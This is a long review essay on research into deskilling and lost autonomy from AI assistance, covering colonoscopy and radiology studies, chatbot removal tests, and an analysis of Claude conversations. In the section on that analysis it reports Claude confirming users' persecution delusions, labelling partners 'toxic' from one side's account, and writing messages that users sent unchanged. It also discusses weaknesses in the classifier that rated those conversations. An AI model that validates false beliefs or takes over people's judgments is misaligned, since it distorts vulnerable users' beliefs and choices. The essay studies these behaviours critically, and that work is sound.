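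These percentages seem to be shares of all the growths doctors found, not of patients. The reply lists 79 high-grade adenomas and 31 cancers without AI, and both percentages imply a total of about 1,720, well below the 2,356 patients in the group. AI helps doctors find many extra small growths, so the dangerous ones become a smaller share even if doctors miss none of them. The groups had equal numbers of patients, so the counts are a fairer comparison. Doctors found nearly as many high-grade adenomas with AI as without it (72 and 79), but fewer cancers (16 and 31). Chance alone would produce a gap in cancers that large about 3 times in 100. The Japanese team thinks the two groups of patients probably differed, because the cancers averaged 2 cm across and would have been hard to miss.

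Even so, Henry and East identify a problem with the construct validity of the detection rate. A doctor can raise the rate by finding more tiny adenomas without getting any better at preventing cancer.

### Later studies in Norway and in radiology

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

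| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. Three of the experienced doctors improved and three declined. For this group, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so the study could have missed a smaller decline than the one in the Polish study.

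Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, because they tested doctors who had permanently lost access to AI, while the Polish doctors were still alternating between days with and without it. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Their study also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may be the ones doctors stop noticing.

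*Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes three senior radiologists who reread 980 chest scans that they had first read before they ever used AI. In between, they had used AI for about 26 months to find nodules, small spots on the lung that are occasionally cancer. They reported nodules in 37.8% of the scans the first time, 26.5% when they reread them just after they stopped using AI, and 43.2% after three months without it. Most of the change involved nodules of 5 mm or less.

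Because the scans were the same each time, a change in patients can't explain these results. But nobody established which nodules were actually there, so a higher figure could mean more false alarms. The radiologists may also have been less thorough about tiny spots in the rereadings, which were for research, than in the original reports, which guided patients' care. That can't explain the rise between the two rereadings, though having seen the scans again three months earlier might. The final figure was higher than the original one, so recovery probably doesn't explain the whole rise. A comparison group of radiologists who had never used AI could have reread the same scans on the same schedule to show how much of the change was due to rereading.

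### Lost skill, less effort or different patients

A fall in unaided detection could mean that doctors have become less able to spot adenomas, that they try less hard when AI is off, or that their patients have fewer adenomas to find, and each explanation predicts different results.

| Evidence | Lost skill | Less effort without AI | Different patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent inspecting the bowel | Little change | Shorter | Little change |
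| Score on a fixed set of recorded colonoscopies, with pay for accuracy | Worse | As good as before | As good as before |
| Effect of a reminder to search carefully | Small | Large and immediate | None |
| Detection at similar centres that didn't get AI | No fall | No fall | Same fall |

Budzyń and colleagues had none of these data. The time doctors spend inspecting the bowel would have been the easiest to collect, and both they and Zhou mention its absence as a limitation.

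Of the three explanations, lost skill seems the least likely in Poland. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did nearly half of the recorded colonoscopies without it, and they did only 18% fewer unaided ones than in the period before. People with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months while practising that much. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a better example of lost skill, from a 2018 study. Accountants who had relied on automated software for more than a decade had forgotten how to do several routine tasks when they lost access to it.

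Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without AI, which describes reduced effort better than lost skill. They cite a mammography experiment in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. They also cite *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022), an eye-tracking study in which 21 people with varying experience watched 29 colonoscopy clips twice, once with AI and once without. Their eyes typically travelled about 6% less with AI (233 cm rather than 249 cm), perhaps because they were waiting for the program to mark something. Participants found as many polyps either way.

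This shows that people search less while AI is on, but the Polish result comes from days when it was off. To link the two, researchers would have to track doctors' eyes on AI-free days, before and after months of using AI. Eye movements alone wouldn't separate effort from skill, since knowing where to look is part of the skill. Adding the test on recorded colonoscopies would help.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials and, in a reply to letters about their study, describe it as hypothesis-generating. Other researchers have randomised the removal of AI, but after short sessions rather than months of professional work. A hospital trial could randomly choose which centres get AI first. The centres still waiting would show how detection changes with the season and the patients, and the difference between the two groups would be AI's effect.

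### Navigating by the stars

If a trial confirmed that doctors lose skill, whether they also lose autonomy would depend on what they needed the skill for. Hardly any sailors can still navigate by the stars, but few are less able to run their lives as a result. A sailor with satellite navigation still chooses where to go, and she can detect a wrong reading without the old skill by comparing it with a second receiver or the coastline.

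In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that many apparent losses are "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts AI to spot polyps may watch every frame less closely and focus more on examining hidden folds of the bowel or deciding what to remove. They consider this shift harmless as long as doctors can still cope when the AI is absent or misleading, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off.

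Unlike navigating by the stars, spotting polyps is a skill a doctor still needs in order to check the program. If the program marks normal tissue, she can look at the spot and judge for herself, but if it misses a polyp, no mark appears on the screen, and she can find the mistake only by searching as if the program weren't there. If she has lost that ability, the program effectively determines what counts as a finding, although she is still responsible for the patient.

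Reduced effort can have the same result, because a doctor who could find the polyp but no longer looks for it won't catch the program's mistake either. But she can start looking again once she realises what has happened. Relying on the program may also be sensible delegation, unless her attention has drifted without her noticing.

Judging the program's marks takes a different ability from searching unaided. Troya and colleagues' participants typically mistook normal tissue for a polyp in 6 clips with AI and 4 without it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Clinical Gaze* (2026), an observational study of colonoscopies with AI, describes doctors who at times removed everything the program marked and others who used their own judgment to decide which marks to ignore. Researchers can't distinguish these two kinds of doctor by their detection rates on days without AI. They could instead show doctors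 recorded colonoscopies in which the program misses some polyps and marks some normal tissue, and count how many errors of each kind the doctors catch before they start using AI and again a year later.

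## Taking AI away after a short session: randomised tests of skill and persistence

The colonoscopy studies covered months or years of AI use, but they did not randomise which doctors became used to AI. Most randomised experiments that take AI away do so after less than an hour or two of use.

In the usual design, called a removal test, researchers randomly assign half the participants to practise a task with an AI assistant and the other half to practise alone. They then take the assistant away and give both groups the same test problems.

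### Fractions with and without a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three removal tests with 1,222 American adults in total. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems that got steadily harder. Of these, 191 had a sidebar with GPT-5, which already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the right answer just by typing "answer?". After the twelfth problem the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

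People who had practised with AI solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 74% for the control group. They also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%.

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this comparison. To make sure everyone could do basic fractions, they had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But someone who couldn't do fractions could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

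The flaw could account for most of the gap. If the AI group began with the same share of such people as the control group, about 44 of them were still among the 185 whose results the researchers analysed. Suppose those 44 would have solved 20% of the test problems however they had practised, and that AI did no harm to the other 141. The AI group's average would then be

(44 × 20% + 141 × 74%) ÷ 185 ≈ 61%,

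which is 13 points below the control group without any effect of AI.

The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone attempted three easy problems before practising, and the researchers excluded only those who got all three wrong or failed the attention check. This removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. This time the control group also had a sidebar, with worked examples they had already seen, and lost it when the AI group lost the AI. The AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%, a difference of 0.20 SD (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36). The difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

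The third experiment replaced fractions with reading comprehension questions of the kind used in American college admissions tests. The 201 participants answered five questions for practice and three in the test. Here the AI group both solved fewer problems and skipped more.

Liu and colleagues counted a skipped problem as wrong, so the share of problems solved reflects both ability and willingness to try. Dividing it by the share attempted gives a rough estimate of how often people succeeded when they tried.

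| Experiment | Practised with | Solved | Skipped | Solved, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, flawed comparison | AI | 57% | 20% | 71% |
| | No AI | 74% | 11% | 83% |
| Fractions, corrected | AI | 71% | 10% | 79% |
| | No AI | 77% | 7% | 83% |
| Reading | AI | 76% | 8% | 83% |
| | No AI | 89% | 1% | 90% |

So giving up explains only part of the gap, perhaps half of it in the reading experiment and less in the others. Liu and colleagues call skipping a measure of persistence that is independent of ability. That seems too strong, because people are more likely to skip a problem they don't know how to solve. A group that has learned less will therefore skip more, even if it is just as willing to work.

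### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the corrected experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and those who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89%.

Because people chose how to use the assistant, these results don't show that asking for answers is harmful and asking for hints is harmless. The group that ignored the assistant practised unaided, just as the control group did, yet scored 12 points higher. Ignoring a chatbot can hardly have taught them more about fractions than not having one. They were probably more diligent people, and those who asked for answers may have been less diligent. The four groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but such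 a short and easy test can't show who will make an effort later.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people used the AI more when requests cost them less. Those who requested help did worse once the AI was gone. Their later skill was more closely related to how much reasoning they had still done themselves than to how often they had asked. Again, the people who asked may have been the ones who found the puzzles hard. If the cost is assigned at random, researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the test scores of everyone given the lower cost with those of everyone given the higher one.

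### A classroom trial with two kinds of tutor

Another solution is to randomly assign the kind of help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) did this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without aids. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had "GPT Base", which worked much like ChatGPT, or "GPT Tutor", which had the solutions and common mistakes in its prompt and was instructed to give hints rather than answers.

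GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower, in relative terms, than those without AI. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students without AI averaged 32 out of 100 on these difficult exams, and GPT Base lowered that by 5.4 points. That drop is about 0.19 SD, almost the same as in the corrected fractions experiment. With GPT Tutor the difference was 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

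The tutor version therefore prevented most or all of the harm, but students learned no more from it than from their books, despite doing far better on the practice problems. The two versions differed in accuracy as well as in giving hints, since GPT Base gave the right answer only about half the time. But its errors don't seem to have caused the harm. They lowered practice scores a great deal, yet students did not do clearly worse on an exam problem when GPT Base had often been wrong about the matching practice problem. The most common message students sent was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used GPT Base as a crutch.

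Students who had used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better. For autonomy, these misjudgements may matter more than the 5-point loss, because a student who believes she is learning as much as ever hasn't decided that the saved effort is worth the lost practice.

### Programmers learning a new tool

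*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 programmers, most with at least seven years of experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (0.74 SD), and wasn't significantly faster. A summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The difference was largest for questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably prepared them for those questions.

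Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they had worked. Twelve people had relied on the assistant to write or repair code, and the average scores of their subgroups ranged from 24% to 39%. The range was 65% to 86% for the subgroups of another twelve, who had asked it for explanations. Each subgroup had only two to seven members, and people had again chosen how to work rather than being randomly assigned.

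In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke accepts that programmers learn less from a task that AI does for them but doubts that they learn less overall. Someone who learns 75% as much from each task would break even by completing a third more tasks. The AI users in this trial didn't work fast enough for that. Goedecke attributes this partly to the half of them who spent most of their time retyping the AI's code by hand, and calculates that the rest were 25% faster than the control group.

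The pilots for this trial also showed that participants in online removal tests may use AI when told not to. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so in the second, after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use AI or calculators but don't describe any such monitoring. If people in the control group secretly used AI while practising, the true effect is probably larger than the measured one. Cheating on the test itself could distort the result in either direction.

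### Brain activity while writing essays

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) is the most widely discussed study of this kind and among the weakest. Kosmyna and colleagues used electrodes on the scalp (EEG) to record the electrical activity of 54 people's brains while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, over three sessions. The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals at different electrodes are related. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them. *PAUSE* (2026) reports that Kosmyna and colleagues called this reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

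The study took AI away only in a fourth session. Eighteen people returned and swapped conditions, so those who had used ChatGPT now wrote alone. Their connectivity did not fully return to normal.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a design like this needs about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also couldn't tell whether the statistics properly corrected for the very large number of comparisons between electrodes. The original study's results and discussion sections contradict each other about which group was better at quoting its essays in the fourth session.

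Even flawless recordings would be hard to interpret as a loss of competence. Stanković and colleagues note that lower connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or less motivation. Someone who can't quote an essay that ChatGPT largely wrote may still be able to write one herself, and she may be right when she tells an interviewer that the essay isn't really hers.

### Missed practice, frustration and effort

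In a removal test the control group keeps practising, so the AI group can score lower after AI is removed even if nobody in it has lost a skill. This is clearest for the programmers, who had no knowledge of Trio to lose because none of them had used it before.

Missed practice is a plausible explanation for the fractions result too. One of the three test problems was the same as one everyone had seen during practice. People in the control group had either solved it themselves or seen the solution after getting it wrong, while many in the AI group had only copied the answer. The test was also harder than the easy problems at the start, so people who hadn't practised would be expected to score lower on it even if they hadn't lost any ability. Those who mainly asked for answers scored 11 points lower.

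To separate missed practice from lost skill, researchers could add a third group that spends the practice period on something unrelated, such as watching a nature film. If this group solved 71% of the test problems, as the AI users did, the AI users would merely have missed the practice. If it solved 77%, using the AI would itself have done some harm.

Two other explanations concern people's state of mind. Losing a useful tool in the middle of a task is annoying, and annoyed people may do worse for a few minutes. Or using AI may lower people's willingness to work at a problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to expect problems to take seconds, and that they also miss the chance to find out what they can do alone. Neither suggestion has been tested, but several additions to the design would help:

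- **A delayed test.** Frustration should be gone by the next day, while the effects of missed practice should remain.
- **An announced removal.** Liu and colleagues had told participants that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. Announcing the removal at the start might make people practise harder, so researchers should announce it to a random half just after practice ends.
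- **Another kind of help removed.** If people do just as badly after losing a printed answer key, the cause is easy answers in general rather than AI. The sidebar of worked examples was a step in this direction, but losing it cost people much less than losing the AI.
- **Pay for correct answers.** If the problem is a lack of effort, money should shrink the gap.

The existing trials provide some of this evidence. The Turkish students knew that an exam would follow and count towards their grades, and the programmers knew that a quiz was coming. Both groups still did worse after using AI, so the effect doesn't require a surprise test or a complete lack of incentives. Effort looks more important in the reading experiment, because adults are unlikely to become much better readers by answering five questions.

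A general loss of persistence would be more serious for autonomy than getting worse at fractions, because people need persistence for almost everything they set out to do. But Liu and colleagues tested people only on the kind of problem they had just practised. To show that the effect is general, researchers would have to let people use AI for fractions and then see how long they work at something different, like a jigsaw puzzle.

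### Tests days or weeks later

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a study of 55 students who took a quiz on the material twice. Those who had used AI scored 41% immediately after the session, compared with 53% for those who hadn't. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. Because the gap lasted two days, passing frustration can't explain it. The AI users also didn't forget faster, so they had apparently learned less to begin with.

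*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) tested students after a longer delay. Brazilian business students had two weeks to prepare a short presentation on AI, with or without ChatGPT, and took a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group 68.5%. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and Barcaui didn't check whether the second group had avoided AI. Because no test was given straight after the presentations, the result can't show that AI users forgot faster, although Barcaui concludes that they did.

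The ChatGPT group studied for 3.2 hours on average, compared with 5.8 hours for the other group. Adjusting for study time reduces the gap between them from 11 points to 6.5. Some students may have been happy to remember a little less about a topic they hadn't chosen if it saved them about two and a half hours.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards (0.27 SD) and 5.1 points higher a week later. The essays they wrote without AI in the second session were also somewhat better in style and relevance.

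The results may differ because the AI replaced different parts of the work. The Turkish students let it solve problems similar to those they later had to solve themselves in the exam. The American students spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching for information, and the test was about what they had read. They most often asked the AI to explain things, as the more successful programmers had. If this is right, a removal test measures the effect of one way of using AI on one skill, not the effect of AI use in general.

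### Why minutes can't stand for years

Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects they found last for hours, or whether they would grow or shrink with daily use. The losses can't simply add up, because if people lost 6 points with every 15-minute session, they would be unable to solve any of the problems after 13 sessions. People also adapt. A student who fails one exam after copying answers may practise properly for the next, and someone who uses AI for a year will still do some tasks without it.

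On the other hand, a short trial with adults could underestimate the harm to children. Adults who let a chatbot do fractions for 15 minutes learned fractions long ago, but a ten-year-old who relies on one for a school year may never learn them and then struggle with algebra.

Longer trials are rare and inconclusive. Contractor and Reyes mention a 12-week chess-training trial, but it compared two kinds of AI help, so it can't show how players would have developed without AI help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people's accuracy on new items immediately after using AI declined over several weeks, while their accuracy before each use didn't detectably change. That looks more like a short-lived effect of each session than a gradual loss of skill. A meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found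 no significant difference in effect between shorter and longer interventions, but the longer studies may also differ in their subjects, students and tests.

Researchers have to use records of ordinary behaviour to measure effects over years. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed use of a commercial mathematics platform over almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI could easily solve, and according to *PAUSE* they later did worse on such material in supervised tests. Comparing kinds of problems helps rule out causes that would affect all of them equally, such as a general decline in motivation. But the researchers inferred AI use from these patterns rather than assigning it.

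*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records suggested that AI was doing more of the work improved more slowly, unless they were on the rosters of elite contests. These contests ban AI, but among newer users who reached one, those who had shifted further towards this style of practice tended to do better. They may have used AI to learn more, or the contest's entry requirements may have filtered out users whose skills had suffered.

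## Signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million chatbot conversations

Records of practice problems can show that people are learning less, but not what they asked a chatbot or what it replied. The companies that run chatbots have records of these conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed a random sample of about 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

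### A definition based on outcomes

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs above the environment. Or she might be short of time and submit a public comment written by the chatbot that misstates her position.

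The parts of the definition about values and actions are close to authenticity. The definition mostly leaves out competence, because it concerns what happens to people rather than what they are able to do. The man in the example could still have written a good comment himself. The part about beliefs is broader than autonomy, since someone who believes an honest mistake in a newspaper can still be forming her own judgments.

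A transcript rarely shows what people value or what they do after the chat, so Sharma and colleagues mainly rated disempowerment potential, or how far a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compare this to a patient's relationship with a doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and knows much more about the illness, so the potential for disempowerment exists even if the doctor never misuses that position.

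They used four levels, from none to severe.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude lets a mistaken statistic pass | Claude supports a questionable belief, such as a self-diagnosis | Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot |
| Value judgments | The user occasionally asks what Claude thinks is right | The user regularly treats Claude as the judge of right and wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgment |
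| Actions | The user asks for input on minor decisions | The user regularly asks what to do about significant ones | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

### How often it happened

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as help with code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each one's potential for distortion. If it rated the potential moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened. It then wrote short descriptions of what the user and the chatbot had done. Software grouped similar descriptions and a model summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private conversations.

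The table combines the paper's results with approximate frequencies from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 1 in 2,100 (0.048%) |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 (0.018%) |

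Personal conversations were much riskier than average. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health, had moderate or severe potential to reduce the user's autonomy in some way. The rate for software development was below 1%, partly because the first model had discarded purely technical conversations.

In the most common pattern of belief distortion, the user looked for confirmation, Claude provided it, and the user built on it. In some severe cases, Claude told users that everyday coincidences proved that family members or intelligence services were persecuting them. In cases involving value judgments, Claude often called a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. In cases involving actions, it typically wrote complete messages to romantic interests, and users seemed to send them unchanged and then come back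 for more.

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. These rates are per conversation, and we don't know how many different people had the conversations. People who have three conversations a day, or about 1,100 a year, would average nearly one such conversation a year, but a small number of people probably have most of them.

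### What the transcripts leave out

A conversation with high potential to reduce someone's autonomy may do no harm. For example, if a man asks Claude forty times what to text his girlfriend, the conversation gets a high rating for actions whether the messages express his feelings better than he could or make him sound like someone else.

The signs of actual distortion are better evidence of a loss, but the requirements were stricter for value judgments and actions than for beliefs. Beliefs counted if the conversation led the user to adopt a false or unfounded belief or become more convinced of one. For value judgments and actions, the user also had to express regret or otherwise disown the result. "None found" for value judgments therefore means that the model found nobody who took a value from Claude, later rejected it and said so in the same conversation. A user whose values had changed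 so thoroughly that she had no regrets wouldn't be counted.

If a woman sends a break-up message that Claude wrote and regrets it the next morning, her regret appears in the data only if she returns to that conversation and mentions it. But some of the people who did complain may have been blaming Claude for their own choices. The summaries include the phrase "you made me do stupid things", which people also say to friends who merely agreed with them.

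Belief distortion is hard to measure because it is hard to tell which beliefs are false. The most common subject of potential distortion was what other people think and feel. If a user says that Claude has opened her eyes to her husband's manipulation, nobody can tell from the transcript whether he is manipulative. There is also no good baseline, because users with elaborate theories of persecution were often already suspicious when the conversation started, and we don't know what they would have come to believe without Claude.

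The study also treats each conversation separately, so it can't show how someone's relationship with the chatbot develops over several weeks, which the randomised trials of chatbot dependence could. If someone opens a new chat every evening to ask whether to leave her husband, each conversation might get a mild rating, although a friend who heard them all would be worried.

### How classifier errors distort rare events

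To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales covering the three kinds of potential and four risk factors, such as vulnerability and emotional attachment to Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Being within one level is a lenient test when there are only four levels. Random guessing would pass it 62.5% of the time, and a model that always answered "mild" would fail only when the right answer was "severe". Because only one person labelled the conversations, we also can't tell how often two people would have agreed.

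A classifier can be accurate on most conversations and still badly misjudge how common a rare event is. A reader's comment on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a forum post about the study, suggests that false positives alone could exceed the rates it reports. The study's own numbers show how this might happen. The 0.076% with severe potential for distorted beliefs is about 1,140 conversations, or roughly 1% of the 110,233 that passed the first filter. Suppose that only 650 of those 110,233 were really severe, and that the classifier caught 90% of them but also wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest:

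- real cases flagged: 650 × 0.9 = 585
- false alarms: 109,583 × 0.005 ≈ 548
- total flagged: 1,133, or 0.076% of all the conversations

This matches the published rate, but nearly half of the flagged conversations would be false alarms, and the true rate would be 0.043%. If the classifier instead raised no false alarms but missed half of the severe cases, the true rate would be 0.15%. Checking 50 conversations isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities, because even a classifier that raised no false alarms in 50 harmless conversations could have a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

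Some flagged conversations were false alarms. One risk factor was treating Claude as a superior authority, but the researchers found that in the second most common type of flagged conversation, users did the opposite and made Claude call them "Master". In a separate test, the first filter also wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

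Sharma and colleagues used a handful of real examples to refine the classifier's instructions for detecting signs of actual distortion. They don't report a measured error rate, but they argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones. They consider their figures for actual distortion a likely lower bound because many people never mention their regret. That is a good reason to think the classifier missed cases, but false alarms could have offset them.

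Another concern is that Claude rated conversations with Claude. If the model wrongly treats a confident verdict on somebody's boyfriend as good advice, it may give such verdicts in conversations and then rate them as acceptable. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions, so outside researchers could have another company's model rate conversations that users donate.

The same model also rated the risk factors. Conversations with more vulnerable or more attached users had higher rates of disempowerment potential. This may well reflect a real connection, but the same pattern would appear if the model tended to give disturbing conversations high scores on everything.

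### The rise over 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied trends using 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential increased over the period, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The share with signs of actual belief distortion reached about 1% in August 2025 and then fell partway back.

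Part of the rise could come from a change in which conversations people choose to rate. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are worrying. If Claude gets better at programming and 300 complaints about broken code disappear, the same 50 conversations make up about 7% of the total instead of 5%. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rates also rose within high-risk subjects such as mental health and personal relationships. It's also possible that more vulnerable people started giving feedback, or that users became more willing to confide in a chatbot. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any single cause.

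### Why users liked these conversations

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. Sharma and colleagues caution that people were rating whole conversations, and that nobody knows how they would have rated different replies.

Timing may also explain part of the difference. Approval of all conversations rose from about 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, and disempowerment potential also rose. Worrying conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when approval was higher overall. Because average approval was 80%, this could account for a gap of up to about 4 points. Comparing conversations from the same month would remove the problem.

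Approval was also above average in conversations with signs of actual belief distortion, and well below average in those with signs of distorted value judgments or actions. We can learn little from the low ratings, because conversations got those two labels only if the user had expressed regret or something similar. The high ratings are more informative. People who don't realise that a chatbot has misled them have no reason to complain, so a thumbs up is no evidence that they would accept the influence if they knew about it.

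Training chatbots to earn approval could make the problem worse. To test this, the researchers had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. They then selected the replies that scored highest on a preference model, a program companies use in training to predict which replies people will prefer. This selection didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common.

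### Delegation and disempowerment

Anthropic emphasises that users were not passive victims. They asked Claude what to do and it told them, so some may have been delegating sensibly.

A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, makes a related objection to measuring lost control by AI adoption. If everybody used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily be disempowered, and many would be glad of the help. A graph of rising use would look the same whether people were achieving more of their goals or had stopped choosing them.

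Sharma and colleagues examined what people delegated and how, which goes further than usage figures. They say explicitly that deference isn't disempowering in itself, yet their rating for actions depends largely on how much people delegate. In one group of conversations rated moderate, users requested complete news articles, mostly on military and political subjects. They gave detailed instructions on style and wanted text that would escape AI detectors. These users seem to have got exactly what they wanted, though readers may have reason to object to the articles.

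The forum post suggests interviewing people about how they use AI, asking whether they feel disempowered, and secretly planting examples that should be rejected among the AI decisions people are asked to approve. The planted examples would show whether a manager who accepts every recommendation is still reading them. A comment on the post warns that such tests mostly catch the errors testers expect, and miss cases where people notice a problem but have reasons not to act, such as fear of legal liability.

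### Testing the chatbot instead of the user

Another approach is to test how chatbots behave. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) scored 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they believe support human agency. They define agency as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately through one's actions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the 500 test prompts used for each behaviour, and OpenAI's o3 graded the replies. Each reply started with 10 points and lost some for each fault. For example, a tutor that gave away the whole answer lost 7.

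| Desired behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for advice but leaves out a crucial fact | 24.2% |
| Avoid manipulating values | Wants to put an unusual value ahead of something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Writes a paragraph with one false statement in it | 39.6% |
| Leave important decisions to the user | Asks the chatbot to make a major life decision and plans to act on the answer | 39.2% |
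| Encourage learning | Asks for help with a problem without being told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a relationship, such as boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values. In a smaller test of nine models from 2026, two Claude models scored 71% and 73%, and models from other developers scored between 31% and 44%. Instructing a model to support the user's autonomy, rather than to be direct and efficient, raised its overall score by 7 to 21 points and its score for leaving important decisions to the user by an average of 30 points. Companies that build apps on these models write their own instructions, so the same model may behave quite differently in two apps.

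People don't agree very well on what good behaviour is. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people grade 900 of the replies. Individual graders' agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. o3's agreement with the human average was 0.58.

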